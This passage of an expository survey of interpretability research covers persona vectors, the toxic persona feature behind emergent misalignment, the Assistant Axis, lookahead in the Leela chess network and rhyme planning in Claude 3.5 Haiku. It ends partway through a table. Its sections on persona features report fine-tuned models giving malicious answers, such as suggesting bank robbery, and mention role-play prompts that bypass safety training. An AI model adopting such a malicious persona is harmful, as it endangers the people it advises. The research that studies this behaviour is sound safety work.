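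Holmov and colleagues also tested an approach common in earlier work, training probes on artificial prompts that state or strongly hint at the user's attributes. These probes reached an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial prompts. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the correct answer was the stated attribute for the artificial prompts and the model's own guess for the natural conversations. Still, a probe that detects a user's stated age may not detect the model's estimate when she never mentions it.

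Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reaches its guess about a user. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. The circuit behind its answer includes neurons that respond to words about gender, so the model's estimate comes from a stereotype about people with such hobbies.

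Patterns in activations can also reflect a text's wording more than the user it describes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a model's activations for written profiles of users' tastes. The activations formed clear groups, but these reflected the profiles' vocabulary. For 1,500 users, the groups matched the genres of the works they had reviewed no better than chance. The activations might still contain a weaker signal for taste, since grouping them mainly picks up their largest differences.

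### How researchers compute a persona vector

A language model can also write in the voice of a particular persona. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how such directions form.

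To find a vector for "evil", the researchers give a model two kinds of instruction, one to act cruelly and one to act harmlessly, and have it answer the same questions. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. A second language model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended character. They average the activations over the tokens of each set of answers and subtract:

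$$v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$$

To steer the model, they scale this vector to a chosen fraction of the length of a typical activation at layer $\ell$, then add it at that layer while the model writes.

The subtraction removes what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subject of the questions, and keeps everything that consistently differs between them. If the cruel answers are also shorter or more sarcastic, the vector will include brevity or sarcasm along with cruelty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a persona all gave vectors that worked, but each brought out different aspects of the persona.

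In saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from various stages of training, persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. They may have formed even earlier, since the method used to find them needs a model that can write coherently. The traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

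The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that pretraining teaches a network many characters and later training selects one.

Models with only pretraining don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had these models continue stories about him. Vectors from these stories changed how the chat model answered when it spoke as itself. The direction for evil can therefore affect both a character in a story and the assistant in a conversation.

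### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) starts from an unexplained change in behaviour, whereas work on persona vectors starts from a trait that the researchers have chosen. Other researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice. For example, a version trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Versions trained on correct advice did not behave like this.

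To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder. Like a transcoder, it breaks a network's activations into features, but it reconstructs the activation itself instead of an MLP's output. They measured which of its 2.1 million features became more active after the bad training, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal the problem. They then steered with the 1,000 features that had increased most and selected the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.

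The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the badly trained versions suppressed such answers. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though models trained on that mix showed no malicious behaviour on the researchers' test.

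Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious persona, because that persona makes such advice more likely. The same persona also makes other kinds of bad behaviour more likely. Similarly, in the restaurant example, a network trained further on reviews that mention cold soup would put more weight on Mia, and would then also predict more rude waiters.

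Six of the ten features involve sarcasm or a related tone, such as satirical advice or scathing reviews. Part of the change may therefore have been in genre. Models trained on obviously wrong advice, which often read like a joke, also gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

The toxic persona feature is more specific than a general tendency to give bad answers. Strengthening it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, which is roughly what one would expect of a criminal who knows the facts. Strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

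Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features produced malicious answers in up to 62% of cases in normal models and nearly eliminated them in models made misaligned by training. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The features thus seem to derive at least partly from descriptions of characters, not only from text with a hostile tone.

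### The Assistant Axis

The helpful AI assistant that chat models normally play is itself a persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared it with 275 other personas, ranging from lawyers and teenagers to ghosts and a hive mind. They used three models from different families: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from answers that showed the role clearly enough, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The models' normal assistant answers lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. The order of the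 roles along this direction was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average over the roles:

$$v_{\text{assistant}} = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

Here $R$ is the number of roles with enough clear examples.

Steering was tested by telling the models to act as professionals, such as economists or programmers, and asking who they were. Without steering, Qwen said that it was a language model made by Alibaba. Steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo, or a software developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma speak in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful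 answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

The axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers ran the chat model's answers through the pretrained version of Gemma, they found almost the same main directions. They also used the axis to steer pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious calling. The assistant apparently inherits many of its traits from helpful people in the training text and acquires the idea that it is an AI later.

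Different characters can have similar positions on the axis. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon. A model's position also changed quickly, depending much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Technical questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own consciousness moved them away. The position may therefore reflect the kind of reply a message calls for, as well as the character speaking.

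### The same axis in 31 languages

If the axis represented one character, it should be much the same in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*) tested this in Qwen3-32B by translating the instructions and questions for 30 roles into 30 other languages and computing a separate axis in each.

The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Random variation between runs can't explain most of this, since the similarity was 0.969 between two English runs and 0.886 between two Swahili runs. Languages with more text on the web were usually closer to English. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though a Chinese company developed the model.

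These differences do not show that the model has 31 different assistants. Each axis runs between the average for the assistant and the average for the other roles, so a change in either one changes the axis. The model also played roles much worse in the less common languages, but its normal answers, without role-playing, showed a similar pattern. The word most closely associated with the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, so most of the axes still had something to do with giving help.

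Yoo and colleagues used steering to test how much the differences between languages' axes matter, using nine languages and prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. When they steered away from the assistant end, using each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. When they steered strongly towards the assistant end, the two axes had similar effects. The parts of the axis that languages share therefore seem to account for most of its influence on this behaviour.

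### A person or a bundle of style cues

The example of the two restaurant reviewers suggests a way to test what a direction represents. Suppose that Mia cycles everywhere and often mentions where she left her bicycle, whether or not she liked the food. Steering with a direction for Mia should make both complaints and mentions of a bicycle more likely, while a direction for negative tone should affect only the complaints. Similarly, in real models, steering with a direction for a person should also change things that the style of the text does not determine.

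Some of the directions affect more than writing style. Karvonen's skill vector changes how often a network wins at chess, and the game transcripts contain no prose whose style could change. Steering LLaMa2Chat to represent the user as poorer changed its answers about which flights existed.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, compared a model's words with its choices. They computed a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B from answers to moral dilemmas and used it to steer the model in games about money. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The dilemmas were about situations such as volunteering and helping colleagues, so the vector affected a kind of decision they had not used to construct it.

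Steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's explanations sound more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them, so the text alone would have been a misleading test of the steering. When deciding how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before, the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. The vector seems to have captured how people talk about forgiveness more than how forgiving people act.

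The opposite of a trait may also need its own direction. Subtracting a little of the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it offer more money in two of the games. Even style can be hard to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors worked best for common features of chatbot text, such as bullet points and a formal tone, and poorly for others, such as rhyme or writing in the third person.

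Sun and Zhang also tested whether a trait is attached to a particular agent. They computed a second vector from answers about whether other people would be altruistic, then had the model predict what the other player would give. This vector shifted the predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. The two vectors were not completely separate, but the model seems to distinguish somewhat between being generous and expecting generosity, which it would not do if the vectors captured only style.

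A bundle of traits can still be an agent model if the network uses it to predict what someone will say or do. The steering results show that models have directions for skill, social position and some character traits, and that steering along them can change decisions as well as wording. Like all steering results, they are weaker evidence of how much a model relies on a direction in ordinary use. They also don't show that the traits belong to one coherent person, and the combined impression of difficult users suggests that some don't.

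Steering experiments also don't show how a trait leads to a choice. When Karvonen's network plays better with the skill vector, it may be computing more of the consequences of each move, or it may be choosing differently among moves it would have evaluated anyway.

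## Lookahead in the chess network Leela

Researchers have studied whether a much stronger chess network than Karvonen's, the one inside the engine Leela Chess Zero, uses lookahead. Lookahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. The network can choose a move in a single pass, without a search program, so any lookahead would have to happen within its layers.

### A network trained to predict a search

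Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to try and the value to judge the positions it reaches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy alone, with the search switched off. The policy is strong even without search. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

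The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A language model has one position for each token, whereas Leela has one for each of the 64 squares of the board, and every square can attend to every other. After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for each square, $s_i$ for moves that start there and $t_j$ for moves that end there. The score of a move from square $i$ to square $j$ is

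$$\ell_{i \to j} = s_i^\top t_j$$

and the network turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. A move's score therefore depends directly on only two squares. If a piece elsewhere on the board affects the choice, information about it has to reach one of those squares first.

The policy learns from games that Leela plays against itself, with a search choosing each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that the training target is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. If $N(a)$ is the number of times the search tried move $a$ from the current position, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives it, training minimizes

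$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p(a)$$

If 480 of 600 visits went to a knight move, for example, the best prediction for that move is 80%.

The policy therefore predicts a search program, whereas Maia predicts people. Predicting the search isn't quite the same as learning to find the best move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that would win most often for a network playing without search.

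Monroe and colleagues trained a newer Leela network on data from searches of 600 nodes, or positions, per move. A network with 15 layers can't go through that many positions one after another. It might instead recognize the kinds of move that the search usually visits many times, or work out a few important lines of play.

### Choosing puzzles that need lookahead

Even strong human players can choose many moves by general principles, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such principles would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning line of at least three moves. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent.

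In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. (Chess players name squares by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8.) Giving up the knight makes sense only because White can then move a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

To find puzzles like this, Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve it. They also discarded it if the large network gave less than 50% to any of those moves, because a network that misses the winning line would not be expected to represent it. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the rest of the line fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

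This selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6.

### Patching the squares of future moves

If the network takes the rook move into account, it must represent that move somewhere. Since the output reads each move from its start and end squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on those squares. They tested this with activation patching.

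For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn or a displaced piece. They kept only changes that made Leela give the original solution a probability below 10% while hardly affecting the small network's output. These changes therefore mattered for a reason that the small network did not detect. In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ at h6.

They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the altered board. If this lowered the probability of the right move from $p$ to $p'$, the loss of log-odds was

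$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will move two turns later. In the late layers it is g6, which the output uses to score the knight move.

The same sequence appeared across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the largest effect on each board from any of the remaining 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

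A heuristic for the knight move based only on the current position would not explain why the activation at h4 matters so much. But the result does not show whether that activation encodes the rook move itself or something vaguer, such as h4's importance in the attack.

The square where the opponent's reply lands had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. They also note that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's first move look worse.

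### Carrying information back to the first move

If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues looked for this transfer by patching the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's end square to the first move's end square. In the knight puzzle, this weight carries information from h4 to g6. The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights all to zero had a much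 smaller effect.

Deleting one of about 1.5 million attention weights can sharply reduce the probability the network assigns to the right move. But the effect was this large in only a minority of puzzles, so other heads probably also carry information about future moves.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the consequences of future moves. Many of Leela's heads attend along the paths of a particular type of piece. By inspecting attention patterns, they identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute which squares it would attack from there.

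To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's end square through the heads for the piece making that move, except back to the square it came from. They left that connection open so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking what the rook heads read from h4, except at d4. The experiment itself used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there were more consequences to work out. The log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

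### Reading the third move from the activations

The last test was a probe for the third move. Jenner and colleagues gave it the same form as an attention weight. If $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, and $t_1$ is the square where the first move ends, the probability it gives to $y$ as the end square of the third move is

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

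where training adjusts the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. A second probe of the same kind goes from the end square to the start square. In the knight puzzle, the first probe starts from g6 and has to find h4, and the second starts from h4 and has to find d4, where the rook is standing.

On held-out puzzles, the probe correctly predicted the end square of the third move 92% of the time from activations after layer 12. The same probe on a network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe could not have computed most of the moves itself. Its accuracy was helped by the choice of puzzles, which all have a predictable continuation that Leela finds, and the probe also receives the end square of the first move. Even so, the activations clearly contain information about the third move, and the patching results show that the network uses information stored on that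 move's end square.

Together, the three tests are good evidence of lookahead as defined above, but they are less informative about how general it is. The network may have learned many combinations, such as a knight sacrifice that lets a rook give mate, each with its own future squares. It would then use future moves to choose the present one, but only where it recognized the combination. All the effects were also generally weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, deleting the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than deleting all the others.

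### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated these tests on longer puzzles with the same network and concluded that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. A probe for the end square of the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than on a network with random weights. Patching the end square of the fifth move had some effect in most groups of five-move puzzles.

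The size of the effect depended on the pattern of squares. If the opponent captured the player's piece on the square it had just moved to, and the player's next move went elsewhere, patching the end square of that next move had a strong effect. If the player's next move instead landed on the square the opponent had just reached, patching had little effect. Cruz found similar patterns whether the moves were the first three of a line or came two moves later. This suggests that the network reuses some of the same machinery at different depths, which would be more general than a separate rule for every combination.

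The attention head L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, mattered mainly in longer lines without checkmate. In some groups of three-move puzzles, patching any single head had little effect.

Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line. He collected 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela chose each about half the time. The first and third moves of the two lines ended on four different squares. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to represent future moves in both lines. L12H12 appeared to carry information back separately within each line.

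This result does not settle whether the network compares the lines, since the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one. If patching lowers the score of one first move, the other becomes more likely even if the network never compared the two. Cruz also says the study cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

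The first tests used puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles it gets wrong, to see whether lookahead fails in these positions or occurs but doesn't determine the answer.

The logit lens shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. Applied to Leela, the method sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the policy output. The resulting policies played better with depth. In a tournament between them, the policy after layer 10 had a rating of 1082, the policy after layer 13 had 1670, and the full network had 2268.

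The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Many of the puzzles it failed were "forgotten", meaning the network would have solved them if it had stopped at an earlier layer. To study these, Sandmann and colleagues applied selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues but kept the forgotten puzzles, which gave them 8,648 positions. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could find the rest of the solution after the first move.

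The solutions to these puzzles usually begin with a check or a capture, and 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela's policy ranked a quiet move highest. But in 97.0% of them, the network's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top move.

The researchers then repeated the three lookahead tests:

| Test | Forgotten puzzles | Puzzles Leela solves |
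|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's end square | Unusually large effect in middle to late layers | Same pattern, with larger effects |
| Deleting the single weight in L12H12 | Log-odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Log-odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |

Lookahead still occurs in the forgotten puzzles, although the evidence for it is somewhat weaker. Part of the difference in the patching results arises because the network already gives the right move a lower probability, so patching can't reduce it as much. Probes on a network with random weights were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so these lines may be harder for any probe to decode.

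In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was still the top choice after the last attention module, and only the final MLP displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had a general preference for safe moves. They measured such preferences with the evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish, which give a score to properties such as the safety of the king. If $c(s)$ is the score of the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move after layer $\ell$, the layer's preference for the property is

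$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

The researchers then steered the activations to reduce these late preferences, using directions computed from ordinary positions instead of puzzles. The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.4%, although it also made the network fail some it had previously solved.

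This is evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the problem, since random directions helped much less. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than restore solutions the network had already found. Because puzzles reward aggressive moves, a network that generally plays more aggressively will solve more of them.

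Leela was trained to predict a search, not to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the search also preferred quiet moves on the forgotten puzzles. They ran the self-play search with its original settings, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Leela's answers were therefore also poor predictions of the search. Positions like these probably never occurred in training, and a preference that suits ordinary games seems to have carried over to them.

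These failures make it harder to predict a network's behaviour from a mechanism found inside it. A researcher who knew only that Leela looks ahead to the rook's checkmate could not be sure that it would play the sacrifice that makes the checkmate possible, because its choice also depends on what the remaining layers add.

### Whether the network searches

Looking ahead along one line of moves is only part of searching. A search generates several candidate lines, evaluates where they lead and compares the results. Jenner and colleagues studied only single lines and did not claim that the network searches.

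Some evidence, including Cruz's experiment with two first moves, suggests that the network generates several lines of play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the attention modules and MLPs of a newer Leela network into sparse features and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel.

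One of their examples suggests that the network does not compare these moves as a search would. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, a move that a search one move deep would find and choose. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that overrated the defensive role of a pawn on g2.

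Leela's preferences can also change from layer to layer in a way that looks like a search trying one move after another. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3 and then moving a rook to h6 for checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues give the probability of each move when they stop the network at various layers:

| Layer | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 at once |
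|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% | 10% |
| 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The queen check loses the queen. The network may work out this loss around layer 11 and reject the move for that reason. But the same numbers could arise if the middle layers favour checks in general and later layers add better heuristics. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find a representation of the queen's capture and show that removing it makes the network favour the check again.

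Evidence of evaluation would be a representation of how good the end of a line is, separate from the representation of its moves. In Jenner and colleagues' knight puzzle, this might be an activation that encodes that White wins after the rook reaches h4. Replacing it with the corresponding activation from a board where Black's king escapes should make the knight move less likely, even if a probe can still decode the rook move. The closest experiment blocked the heads for the arriving piece, but it blocked everything those heads read from the square, not just a judgement of the result.

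The opponent's replies would provide a good test of whether Leela compares alternatives, because a search for the best move has to assume that the opponent will choose well. Suppose White considers sacrificing a knight on g6. Black could take the knight or move the king to safety, and only the king move avoids checkmate. A network that searched would reject the sacrifice because of the king move, so if researchers disrupted its representation of that reply, it should rate the sacrifice more highly. The existing patching studies found no large effect from the squares of the opponent's moves, but their puzzles mostly left the opponent with one obvious reply, so there was little to compare.

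DRC, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, provides stronger evidence for more of these steps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They used probes to read, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and in some examples the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The plans also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. When the researchers added the probes' vectors to the activations to steer the agent onto a longer path, it took that path and solved the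 level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Steering it to push a box along a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, while vectors from random probes worked in at most 34% of cases in either test. The evidence that DRC evaluates its plans still rests mostly on individual examples. DRC is also a less direct test of what prediction produces, because it learned from rewards for solving puzzles rather than by predicting another player. It can also revise a plan by running the same layers repeatedly, whereas Leela has only one pass through its 15 layers.

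The search that Leela was trained to predict also passes information back from later positions to the first move. The L12H12 results resemble this step, so Leela may carry out a small part of the search itself. There is no comparable evidence that it carries out the rest, such as trying moves in turn, averaging the results and choosing where to search next.

### How far the results extend

Jenner and colleagues kept only about one in forty of their initial puzzles, mostly because the small network could already solve the others. Their results therefore don't show how often lookahead matters in an ordinary game. Many positions have several good moves and no forced line, and heuristics may be enough in those positions.

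Puzzle results can also be a poor measure of how well a network plays. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a newer Leela network in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 rating points. The safety preferences that lead Leela to fail some puzzles may be useful in most games.

The findings also come from a single family of networks. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran their steering and lookahead tests on only one, the one Jenner and colleagues and Cruz had studied. Leela's output for a move is computed from the move's start and end squares, which may partly explain why the network stores future moves on those squares. A chess network with a different output might look ahead without storing moves like this, and the same tests could miss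 that lookahead.

Chess also makes lookahead unusually easy to study. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a forced line has a definite correct continuation. The network has a separate position for each square, including the squares where future moves end, so researchers knew in advance where to look for those moves. A language model has no position for a word it has not yet written, so a planned rhyme is harder to locate.

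## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations at a line break, before the model began the line that would end with the rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment on this small commercial model, released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

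A model could improvise the second line, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to the rhyme and then choosing a final word that makes sense and rhymes with "grab it". Alternatively, it could choose "rabbit" before starting the line. This is forward planning if a representation of the later word causes the model to produce that word. It is also backward planning if the model chooses the words in between so that they lead naturally to the planned one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

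### How researchers build an attribution graph

The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

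$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the error in these estimates plus a penalty for using many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its estimates had a normalized error of 21.7%.

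The researchers then build a version of the model for one prompt. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' real output at every token and layer. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so each position reads from earlier positions exactly as much as it did in the real run. The resulting model gives the same output as the real one, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match does not show that the two compute the output in the same way.

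With the attention patterns fixed, it is simple to calculate how much one feature influences another. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its direct influence on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. The target's total input is the sum of these influences. Suppose that a feature for "rabbit" receives 3 from rhyme features, 1 from features for "carrot" and 1 from error terms. Its total input is 5, and the rhyme accounts for 60% of it.

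The researchers draw the graph by tracing these influences backwards from one output word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph to the features that most affect the output. This typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes but loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group similar features by hand, so several features for "rabbit" can appear as one item.

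The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing features in the real model and observing the output. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph suggests that the model first identifies the state as Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the output changed to "Sacramento".

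If the graph shows one feature directly activating another, a test that suppresses the first is almost bound to lower the second, because the researchers calculated that link from the same weights and fixed attention patterns. Effects further along the chain are better evidence, especially changes in the words the model outputs.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "rabbit". If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and for the meaning of the line should have come together only at the end. Instead, an important part of the graph ran through the line break after "grab it", which the model processes as a token of its own. The main path has three steps:

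1. Features at the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. When the model reaches the end of the second line, the candidate features activate features that make it output "rabbit".

The features for the candidate words are ordinary ones that also represent those words in other text, so a "rabbit" feature at the line break might mean only that a poem about a carrot is likely to mention rabbits. The researchers had to change the feature to find out whether it helps determine how the line ends.

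### Changing the features at the line break

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and changed only the features at the line break. In another, they made similar changes but let Haiku write the whole second line, and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word appeared. The table shows the most common endings reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

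| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
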